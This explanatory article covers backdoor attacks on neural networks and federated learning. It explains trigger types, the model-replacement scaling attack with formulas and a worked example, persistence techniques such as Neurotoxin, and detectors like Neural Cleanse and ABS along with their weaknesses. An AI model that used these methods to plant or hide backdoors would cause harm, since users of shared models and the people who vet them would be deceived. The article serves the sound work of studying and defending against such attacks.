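# Detecting backdoors in trained neural networks, and why detection struggles against model replacement in federated learning

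## What is a backdoor, and where could one be looked for in federated learning?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that makes it give an answer an attacker chose in advance on certain inputs, while it works normally on all others. The feature of an input that activates the backdoor is called the trigger, and in a classifier, the attacker's chosen answer is called the target label. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples to somebody else's training data, or by training the whole model and handing it over. An attacker can also plant one through federated learning, in which participants (such as phones or companies) train models on their own data and a server averages them into one shared model.

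Researchers have built many methods for inspecting a trained model for backdoors. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model. It also claimed that none of the existing defences can work in federated learning, because each has to examine either the training data or the resulting model, and federated learning keeps the participants' data and individual models confidential. Judging that claim requires knowing what a backdoor changes in a model and what the server receives in a round of training.

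### Two kinds of trigger

The best-known image example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a classifier for American traffic signs and added to its training data pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled these pictures "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

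Text models can be backdoored in much the same way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored a next-word predictor, the kind of model used in phone keyboards, to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria is". The trigger is the opening of the sentence, and the target label is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000.

These examples differ in whether anyone has to tamper with the input. A pixel-pattern backdoor responds to a pattern that the attacker adds to the digital image, such as the yellow squares that Gu and colleagues pasted into their test pictures. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature of unmodified inputs, so anyone who happens to type the pasta sentence gets the attacker's suggestion. By this definition, the photographed Post-it note is also a semantic trigger, since nobody edited the photograph. For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars, which their backdoored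 classifier labelled as birds. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates can choose a feature that does not occur by accident, such as an unusual hat.

In a more recent example, *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a hair-colour classifier to give the same answer for anyone wearing sunglasses. They produced the training pictures with image-editing software, but a person in front of a camera could trigger the backdoor by putting on a pair. They also criticise most federated experiments for still using synthetic patches in the corner of an image, which a defence can isolate more easily than a natural feature. A good result against corner patches is therefore only limited evidence that a defence would work against natural triggers such as green cars.

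### Why ordinary testing misses it

A model is usually checked by measuring its accuracy on a test set that its trainer has not seen. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who does this and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches some threshold. Their honest traffic-sign classifier scored 90.0% on clean images. A version with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3%, and another, with a picture of a flower as the trigger, scored 90.2%. No threshold could accept the honest classifier and reject both backdoored ones. The test images contained no yellow squares or flowers, so they never activated either backdoor.

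A test set may well contain the trigger for a semantic backdoor, but this is of limited help in detecting it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. If a test set held green cars in about that proportion, a network that got every one of them wrong would lose roughly 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. A defender who already suspected green cars could test for them in minutes, but the trigger is secret and could be almost anything.

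A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered at test time to fool an unmodified model. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries between a model's classes, whereas a backdoor attack moves them. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the two also differ in timing, since a backdoor attack embeds something during training and invokes it at test time, while an adversarial (or "evasion") attack acts only once the model is in use.

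Bagdasaryan and colleagues go further and call pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to interfere twice to achieve what a single alteration at test time would. This seems to overlook the backdoor attacker's freedom to choose the trigger. An adversarial attacker has to use whatever alteration fools the model, while Gu and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker's free choice could make a sticker on a stop sign less noticeable. Semantic backdoors plainly have the advantage over adversarial examples. An attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign could use a backdoor without touching the billboards, instead of having to deface hundreds of them with adversarial alterations.

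In experiments, a trigger can work on a model that has no backdoor. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested triggers that the attacker optimises against the current model. On CIFAR-10, these triggers produced the target label on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. The model contained no backdoor at that stage, so a detector that reported none would have been correct.

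### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning at Google with phones in mind. The text people type and the photos they take are valuable for training but often too private to collect, so the data stay on the phone and the server sends the model there to be trained.

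A round begins with selection: the server picks a random subset of the participants and sends each of them the global model, meaning the shared model as it stands at that moment. Each selected participant trains this model further on its own data, typically for a few passes, and ends up with a slightly different local model. It subtracts the global model from the local one, weight by weight, and sends back the difference, which is its update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model, and starts the next round from there. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the last step as

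$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, written as a list of weights, and $G^{t+1}$ is the global model at the end of the round. $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s local model after training, so the bracket is that participant's update. The server selected $m$ of the $n$ participants for this round. The server's operator sets the global learning rate, $\eta$, to control how far the global model moves in one round.

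The formula sums over the $m$ selected participants but divides by all $n$. If $\eta = n/m$, the new global model is exactly the mean of the local models. A smaller $\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way towards that mean. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, $n$ was 100, $m$ was 10 and $\eta$ was 1, so each round moved the global model a tenth of the way. Their word predictor had 83,293 participants, with 100 selected per round and $\eta = 800$, which comes close to replacing the global model with the mean. In both cases a single update enters the global model with a weight of about one hundredth. However, the formula does not limit the size of an update, so a participant can scale up a malicious update until it survives the averaging, an attack called model replacement.

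McMahan and colleagues originally gave more weight to participants with more training examples. The formula above weights all participants equally. Dao and colleagues give a security reason for equal weighting. The server cannot check how much data a participant has, so an attacker could exaggerate the amount to gain influence.

### Why honest updates differ so much

Statisticians call data i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn independently from the same source. If a server shuffled all the training examples and dealt them out at random, each participant's data would be i.i.d. and would look like a small copy of the whole. Federated data are non-i.i.d. because each phone holds what its owner photographs and types, which differs in kind from one person to another. McMahan and colleagues note that if the data were dealt out at random, a participant's loss,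 the measure of error that training tries to reduce, would on average equal the loss over everyone's data. When the data are non-i.i.d., one participant's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Participants also hold different amounts of data, since some people use an app far more than others.

A participant therefore trains for several passes on a small, unusual dataset, and its local model overfits. In one word predictor, about 94% of the weights encode individual words, and training changes only those for words that occur in the participant's text. Two people who write about different things therefore change largely different parts of the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who studied this model, found the participants' updates to be almost orthogonal, meaning that the direction of one reveals almost nothing about the direction of another.

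They also measured how inaccurate an honest participant's local model can be. Starting from a CIFAR-10 global model with 91% accuracy, they ran 100 more rounds without an attacker. At least once, 28 of the 100 participants submitted a model with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. This was partly due to a high learning rate in local training, so the figure may not hold at lower rates. However, these rounds came late in training, when local models should be closest to the global model. The global model stays accurate because these deviations mostly cancel out when the local models are averaged.

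Experimenters often have to create this variety themselves. Some datasets have natural divisions, such as handwriting sorted by writer or Reddit posts sorted by user. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually divide the images at random using a Dirichlet distribution. Lower values of its one parameter give each participant a more lopsided mix of classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set it to 0.9, while Dao and colleagues set it to 0.5 and found values as low as 0.2 in other papers. Two papers that report results on "non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10" may therefore have tested a defence under quite different conditions.

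### Three places to look

A defender at the server could look for a backdoor in a participant's update, the model that participant submitted, or the global model after averaging.

The update is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier has 2.7 million weights, and their word predictor has 10 million. The defender can compute the update's length and direction as a vector and compare it with the other updates in the same round. But the defender can't see the model's behaviour in the list, since no entry corresponds to green cars or to birds.

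The server can recover the submitted model by adding the update to the global model, which it already has. This adds no information, but it gives the defender a working network to test by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs or the activity of its internal units. These tests need suitable inputs, and a federated server normally has no data of its own. Dao and colleagues object to defences that assume the server has clean data, arguing that the assumption contradicts the privacy that federated learning exists to provide. Strange behaviour in the submitted model is also weak evidence of malice, because the model is an intermediate product, fitted to one person's data and sometimes very poor at the main task.

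The global model after averaging is the one that people use. It is accurate after enough training, and it most resembles the finished models that most backdoor detectors were designed to inspect. Participants can inspect it too, since the server sends it to them every round. But a backdoor found at this stage is already in the shared model, and the average does not show whose update introduced it.

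Some servers run secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Goldblum and colleagues observe that this makes it impossible to screen incoming models for corruption, which leaves only the global model to inspect. The confidentiality argument of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is therefore strongest for updates and submitted models, and does not apply to the global model, which the server already holds.

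### How researchers score attacks and defences

Main-task accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model answers correctly. It is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, for example, reached only about 19% without any attack, because most next words are unpredictable. A defence that lowers main-task accuracy makes the model less useful, even if it stops every backdoor.

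Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it on triggered samples from every class except the target. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) explains that inputs already in the target class would inflate the figure. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attack with "bird" as its target label failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds. Test images for semantic backdoors are also scarce. For green cars, the same researchers made 1,000 test inputs by rotating and cropping three images held back from the attacker's training, so a rate near 100% there is based on only three photographs.

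In federated learning the rate also changes from round to round, as honest updates overwrite the backdoor or malicious ones restore it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. Dao and colleagues report the average rate over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack and the highest rate in any round. A backdoor that appears and quickly fades would count as successful by the single-round standard but could have a low average.

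Recall and false-positive rate measure the detector's performance. *MARS* (2025) defines recall, also called the true-positive rate, as the share of backdoored submitted models that the defence flags, and the false-positive rate as the share of honest submitted models that it flags by mistake. The same definitions apply to detectors that examine finished models, except that each case is a separate trained network. Dao and colleagues measure false positives only in rounds without an attacker, which shows the downside of running a defence when there is no attack.

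Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can discard many honest updates. Suppose a server receives ten updates a round, and an attacker submits one malicious update every hundred rounds. Over a hundred rounds, a detector with perfect recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch the malicious update and discard about fifty honest ones. If it flags unusual updates, many of those fifty will come from people with unusual data, and including their data is a large part of the reason for using federated learning.

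## How can one participant replace the shared model?

The simplest attack on federated learning is to poison the training data. The attacker mixes mislabelled examples, like Gu and colleagues' stop signs, into one participant's data, trains normally and sends in the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this attack as their baseline, and it mostly fails. In their experiments, averaging cut each update to about a hundredth of its size. Honest updates in later rounds then overwrite whatever part of the backdoor survives. The attack only makes progress if the server selects the attacker often, and even then the poisoning is slow.

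Model replacement gets round this dilution by scaling up the malicious update, and some simple algebra gives the factor.

### Solving for the malicious model

Suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that performs the main task well and also contains the backdoor. They want $X$ to be the next global model. If $G$ is the current global model and $\tilde{L}$ is the model the attacker submits, the averaging rule becomes

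$$X = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\left[(\tilde{L} - G) + \sum_{\text{honest}}(L_i - G)\right]$$

and solving for $\tilde{L}$ gives

$$\tilde{L} = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{\text{honest}}(L_i - G)$$

The attacker has $X$, and the server has sent them $G$. They cannot see the honest updates in the last term, but they can leave that term out. Once the global model is close to convergence, the honest updates roughly cancel. This leaves

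$$\tilde{L} \approx \gamma(X - G) + G, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the scaling factor. Leaving out the honest updates costs the attacker little. The new global model will be $X$ plus the step that the honest participants' updates would have produced anyway, and near convergence that step is small.

In an example with $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so that $\gamma = 100$, a single weight is 0.50 in the global model, and the attacker wants it to be 0.53. They submit $100 \times (0.53 - 0.50) + 0.50 = 3.50$, which is an update of 3.00. The server divides the update by 100 and adds the resulting 0.03 to the old value, which gives 0.53. If the honest updates for this weight add up to 0.04 instead of cancelling, the result is 0.5304. The table gives the outcome for other scaling factors, assuming the honest updates do cancel.

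| Scaling factor | Submitted value | Value after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.53 | 0.5003 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 6.50 | 0.56 |

The scaling factor the attacker needs depends on how the server averages updates. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, consider a server that divides by the number of participants selected in the round instead of by the total number of participants. If everyone has the same amount of data, the factor is the number selected divided by the server's learning rate. The factor was 30 in their experiments. They expect a realistic phone deployment to have ten million users or more but to select only 100 to 1,000 per round. With this averaging, the attacker does not need a larger factor when the total population grows.

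### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs $n$ and $\eta$ to calculate $\gamma$ exactly, but the server might not reveal either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising $\gamma$ from round to round and measuring how well the backdoor works in the resulting global model. This requires the attacker to be selected more than once or to control more than one participant.

The estimate does not have to be very good. In their word-prediction experiments, where a factor of 100 gave full replacement, the backdoor still worked well at lower values, which also kept the submitted model closer to the global model and more accurate on the main task. Values well above 100 did not ruin the global model's main-task accuracy either. But *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports from its own experiments that scaling can significantly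 reduce main-task accuracy, and concludes that a practical attacker should never use it. An attacker therefore can't count on a badly chosen factor going unnoticed.

The attack also works best late in training. In early rounds the participants are all learning the same common patterns, such as frequent words, so their honest updates add up to a large change that overwrites the weights holding the backdoor. In a 10,000-round experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. The attacker cannot choose when the server selects them, but they can test each global model they receive and behave honestly until it is accurate enough. Deployed federated models often keep training after they converge, which gives the attacker more chances.

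### What the attacker controls

An attacker who can only poison data chooses some of the examples, and an honest procedure trains on them. In federated learning, the attacker may control a whole participant, for instance by infecting a phone with malware. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that this attacker controls the participant's training data, training procedure and final weights, and can change tactics from round to round. They assume no control over the server's averaging or anything the honest participants do. The frameworks they considered do not check that a participant has trained correctly.

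Their word-prediction attack used most of these powers. An ordinary participant trains on sequences of 64 words and computes the loss at every word. The attacker replaced the end of each sequence with the trigger sentence and computed the loss only at its last word. Training therefore taught the model to predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" and changed little else. The attacker also used a learning rate of 2, compared with 20 for honest participants, to keep the backdoored model close to the global one. The attacker scaled up the weights only after this training. An attacker who controls the loss function can also add a penalty for anything a known detector would flag, a technique called constrain-and-scale.

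A participant can also strengthen its attack by choosing the order of its training examples, which someone who only slips bad examples into a dataset can't control. Participants train on their data in small batches, and *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared spreading poisoned examples evenly over the batches with concentrating them in a few. Saving them for the end of local training made the attack considerably more effective, particularly when participants' data differed, and required only a fraction as many poisoned examples.

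### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on their CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 participants and their word predictor with about 83,000 participants, each a Reddit user. They used a scaling factor of 100 for both. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, as many as an honest participant, and on nearly all the images with the backdoor feature, such as 27 of the 30 green cars. Honest participants had no images with that feature.

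In the single-shot attack, the attacker took part in only one round, with five rounds before it and 95 after. The attack success rate rose to almost 100% immediately after the malicious submission and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. A single round of data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor. The attacker could also insert ten word-prediction backdoors in one submission. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

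Pixel-pattern backdoors were harder for the attacker. Replacement worked only when the attacker trained on 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the model classified nearly every image as a bird. Those 20,000 images are 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far more than one of a hundred participants would normally hold.

The researchers also compared the two methods when the attacker controls a fixed share of the participants and the server selects them at random. They averaged the success rate over 100 rounds:

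| Task | Share needed with model replacement | Share needed for a similar result with data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 20% |
| Word prediction (about 50% success) | 0.01% | 2.5% |

For word prediction, 0.01% is about eight users, and the server would select one of them roughly once in 100 rounds, so success with so few users has to come mainly from the backdoor surviving between submissions. The data-poisoning figure is less certain. The percentage in the results works out to about 2,000 users, but the introduction to the same paper gives 400 out of 80,000, or 0.5%. On either figure, data poisoning needs at least fifty times as many participants as model replacement.

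These are early results on small models. When Dao and colleagues repeated the single-shot attack in 2025 with a fixed pixel pattern and no defence, the average success rate was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. Their models were also small, with fewer than 20 million weights, and their attacker controlled 10% of the participants instead of one.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks with random selection, between 1% and 10% malicious participants, and devices that differed in speed and connection quality. The attack they label as replacement had little success on two datasets of tabular records. But their realistic setting also rules out scaling, which replacement needs to work, so they tested only what an attacker can do without it. Their result is weak evidence about whether a scaled update would succeed on those datasets. Several other attacks still did well on images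 and text.

### How long the backdoor lasts

The backdoor begins to fade when the attacker leaves, and how fast it fades depends partly on the trigger. In the original experiments, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls outlasted one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' images, so honest training is more likely to overwrite that backdoor. Among the sentence backdoors, "like driving Jeep" faded relatively quickly, probably because many people write "like driving", but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Sentences with an unusual opening and a common last word lasted longer, because honest participants rarely change the weights for words they rarely use.

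These experiments favoured the attacker, because no honest participant had correctly labelled examples of the backdoor feature. The researchers acknowledge that the backdoor fades faster when honest data contain something similar. Sun and colleagues let honest participants have correct examples when they tested an attack meant to make a digit classifier read certain people's handwritten 7s as 1s. The attack's success depended heavily on how often a malicious participant appeared, and declined once fewer than 1% of users were malicious. Inserting a backdoor once may be enough for an advertising slogan nobody else types, but it would be much less reliable for ordinary handwriting.

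Persistence also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the original single-shot backdoors weakened after insertion and then recovered without further help from the attacker. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a similar recovery on CIFAR-10 with a scaling factor of 100. Success began to rise after 20 rounds and reached nearly 70% after 100, while on the other datasets it approached zero. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), a single-shot attack that divides the trigger among several malicious participants still worked on 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images after 120 rounds, but on only 0.95% of traffic signs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the attacker's low learning rate. The attacker's model sits close to the global model, and few of the models immediately around it contain the backdoor. Honest updates first move the global model away, but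 later training often leads it back to a region where the backdoor works.

Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate let poisoned updates take effect sooner but also let honest updates remove the backdoor sooner once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to insert and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Smaller updates over many rounds

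A scaled update is easy to notice because it is so large. In the worked example, it is a hundred times as large as the change the attacker wants. A server that can see individual updates could reject it for its size or shrink it by norm clipping. Later attackers therefore sent smaller updates over many rounds, and had to stop honest training from erasing the backdoor in between.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain the erasure using the example of a single weight. If the backdoor depends on a weight that the attacker raised, any honest update that lowers it after the attacker leaves may remove the backdoor, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks with every round. They therefore put the backdoor in weights that honest participants seldom change much.

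The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to predict the next one. They find the small percentage of weights that changed most and set the gradient to zero for those weights while training on the poisoned data, so that only the others change. This works because a few weights account for most of the length of a typical honest update. If the attacker excludes too many weights, the backdoor becomes too hard to learn.

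In these experiments the server always clipped long updates, so the attacker could not fully replace the model in one step. Instead, the attacker controlled one of the ten devices selected in each of at least 40 rounds, the fewest in which ordinary poisoning reached 100% success on all the triggers. On a Reddit word predictor with 8,000 devices, the ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attacker left, while the Neurotoxin backdoor took 67 rounds. In a larger test with 100 devices per round, 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious, and the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds while Neurotoxin lasted 154.

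Neurotoxin requires the attacker to participate repeatedly. *DOPA* (2025) reports much lower success with a 50-round attack than the original paper did, and a significant improvement when the attack lasted 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues point out that some attack schedules are very unlikely. If the server selects 10% of participants at random each round, a given participant has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row. An attacker with many devices has better odds of being selected, but Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin works less well when those devices hold different data, because each device then avoids a different set of weights. They also note that the original study used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor.

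More recent attacks are reported to last far longer. In *SPA* (2025), the attacker shapes the backdoor to resemble the target class's normal features inside the network, so that honest training is less likely to remove it. With three malicious participants active over 100 rounds and no defence, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. Spacing out the malicious updates may also help. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that backdoors from continuous attacks settled below 25% success within 53 rounds, while those from sparse attacks took 250. The continuous attacks produced stronger backdoors at first, so an attacker may have to choose between initial strength and durability.

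Smaller malicious updates are harder for the server to detect because each one can pass for an honest participant's. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes Neurotoxin as a harder case for defences that look for unusual lengths or directions. Dao and colleagues' results show that update size matters even without Neurotoxin. They tested a server that discards the highest and lowest submitted values for each weight before averaging. On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the success rate of the scaled single-shot attack from 99.4% to 0.8%. When malicious participants instead sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, the attack succeeded 82.6% of the time against the same defence.

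Repeating the attack gives the server more chances to catch the attacker. If a detector caught one malicious update in five, it would flag about eight out of forty, which would reveal that an attack was under way. But the other 32 would still enter the global model, and if they came from different devices, the server could not use the eight it caught to identify them. Inspecting the global model avoids this problem because the backdoor has to work there, however many updates it took to insert.

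## How can a trigger be reconstructed from a finished model?

A defender who suspects a backdoor in a finished model can use the model's weights to search for a trigger by optimisation. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights, trigger inversion keeps them fixed and adjusts a change to the input until the model gives one chosen output for nearly every image. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, and most later methods for images build on it.

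### Searching for the smallest patch

A large enough patch will make almost any classifier give almost any answer. If a picture of a cat covers most of a photograph of a dog, the model will probably answer "cat", with or without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest patch that produces a given answer. In a clean model, the patch has to outweigh everything in the photograph that looks like a dog. A backdoored model responds to the trigger whatever else the image shows, so a patch no larger than the trigger is enough.

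The search describes a patch in two parts. The mask, $m$, has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how much of the original image to replace there. The pattern, $\Delta$, holds the replacement colours. Applying both to an image $x$ gives

$$(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Most real patches either replace a pixel fully or leave it unchanged, but intermediate values let gradient descent grow or shrink the mask gradually.

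For a given label $y_t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the model and $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently answers $y_t$. The mask's size $|m|$ is the sum of its values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search returns a large patch, and if it is too high, the patch shrinks until it stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the clean images. They repeat the search for every label, since any of them could be the attacker's target.

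*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this is the same problem as finding the smallest adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a model when pasted onto an image. The method therefore assumes, though its inventors did not put it in those terms, that adversarial patches for clean models are larger than triggers.

### Deciding which patch is too small

Neural Cleanse compares the masks for different labels within the same model. It looks for an unusually small one using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

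Suppose a model with ten classes produces masks of sizes 62, 58, 65, 60, 63, 59, 61, 64, 57 and 12. The median is 60.5. In the same order, the distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 48.5. The median of these distances is 2.5, which is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives about 3.71. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number:

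$$\frac{|12 - 60.5|}{1.4826 \times 2.5} \approx 13.1$$

The last label's index exceeds the threshold of 2, so the defender flags it as the backdoor's target. No other label has an index above 1.3. If the defender used the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead, the last mask would be only about three standard deviations from the mean, because that mask itself inflates the standard deviation.

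The 95% figure associated with an index above 2 describes how rarely a single value from a normal distribution lies so far from the centre. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) overstates the result by treating this as a probability of more than 95% that the model is backdoored. The figure also applies to each label separately, so in a model with 1,283 labels and normally distributed mask sizes, about 29 labels would fall below the threshold by chance. In a face recogniser with that many labels, Wang and colleagues found the true target but wrongly flagged 23 others. The clean version of the same model produced no such outliers, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

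### The original results

*Neural Cleanse* tested six backdoored models, which recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs or faces. In four of them, the trigger was a white square in the corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers that another research group had backdoored, with triggers covering 7%. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. This was impressive in 2019, when no general detector existed, but six models are too few to establish an error rate.

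The reconstructed triggers did not always match the originals. For the traffic-sign model, the search found a patch of size 14.7 in the same place as the attacker's 16-pixel square. For the two borrowed face recognisers, it found patches that were in different places from the attacker's triggers and roughly six and eleven times smaller. Those backdoors evidently responded to a wider range of inputs than the attacker intended.

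A substitute trigger is good enough for detection, but it can mislead a defender who wants to repair the model. In one of the face recognisers, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining was more effective. They trained each model for one pass on clean images, usually a tenth of the original training set, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them while keeping the correct labels. The attacker's triggers then worked on at most 6.7% of images in any of the six models.

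Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on pretrained image models, uses a version of Neural Cleanse that runs a 300-step search for each class and ranks the classes by average mask value.

### What the method assumes

The search needs clean reference data, and it works better with more. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering 6% of the image. It detected about 67% of them when it could use all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per class. With so few images, the search can find a patch that makes the model assign those images to the target class but doesn't work on images in general.

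The trigger also has to be small compared with the patches for clean labels. In the worked example, the test would flag a mask of 53 but miss one of 54. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. In the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image, and they suggest that more labels make the clean patches larger. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where the method caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the image and none above 6%. The number of labels cannot fully explain this difference, because Wang and colleagues detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on handwritten digits, which also have ten classes.

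Most labels must be free of backdoors for the small masks to stand out. If five of the ten labels in the example had backdoors with masks of 12, the index for each of the five would be only 0.67. In practice the test can fail when a smaller share of labels have backdoors. On traffic signs it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had them, although the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly. The test cannot work on a model with only two labels, because both masks are equally far from the median and the index is 0.67 however small one of them is.

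However, each extra label requires another search. For the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the searches early and finishing them only for the 100 most promising labels and a random sample of the rest. A next-word predictor may have 50,000 labels, and would therefore need many more searches.

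The basic search also assumes that the trigger works on any input. An attacker can train a backdoor that affects only one class, for example one that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues detected such a backdoor in a digit classifier this way, but 43 types of traffic sign would require 1,806 searches.

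Even when all these conditions hold, the search may find a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 model to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a shape like a wing. For the deer class, which had no backdoor, it produced what looked like an antler. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also reports working patches for clean classes as well as backdoored ones. Detection may miss a real backdoor if the search finds a wing that is too large to seem suspicious, and it could flag a clean model if the search finds a small antler.

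### Starting from a neuron

Liu and colleagues propose ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which uses the network's internal neurons to guide the search for a trigger. It is named after experiments that apply a current to part of a brain and observe the effect. Liu and colleagues reason that a backdoor trained to work on every image will probably leave at least one neuron that can force the target label by itself.

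The defender passes a clean image through the network and records every neuron's activity. They then vary one neuron's activity, keep the others in its layer fixed, and observe how the score for each label changes. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron's activity from 20, its value on a clean image, to around 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the network's answer. The defender repeats this with images from other classes and looks for neurons that have the same effect on all of them.

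Some benign neurons also raise a label's score because they represent a strong feature of that class. Such features often belong to several classes, so ABS ranks neurons by how much more they raise their top label than the second one. It then searches for an input pattern that activates a suspicious neuron to the required level, and checks whether applying the pattern to the other clean images produces the same label. This usually fails for a benign neuron because its activity cannot change much without changing other neurons too.

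Because a universal backdoor should show up from any starting image, one image per label is enough. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and report detection rates above 90% in most settings. The method doesn't require the trigger to be small, but it assumes that one neuron alone can activate the backdoor and that the defender can identify that neuron. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the responsible neuron ranked 134th, so a search based on the top ten missed the backdoor. Testing groups of neurons would relax the first assumption but greatly increase the number of combinations to try.

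### Spending the search on promising labels

Shen and colleagues kept Neural Cleanse's patch search but changed how it divides computing time among individual searches. Checking a model with $N$ labels takes $N$ searches for backdoors that work on any input and $N(N-1)$ for those that affect one source class. The total is $N^2$, or a million for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Stopping early and keeping only the smallest patches can miss the true target, because its patch sometimes starts out larger than most others and shrinks later.

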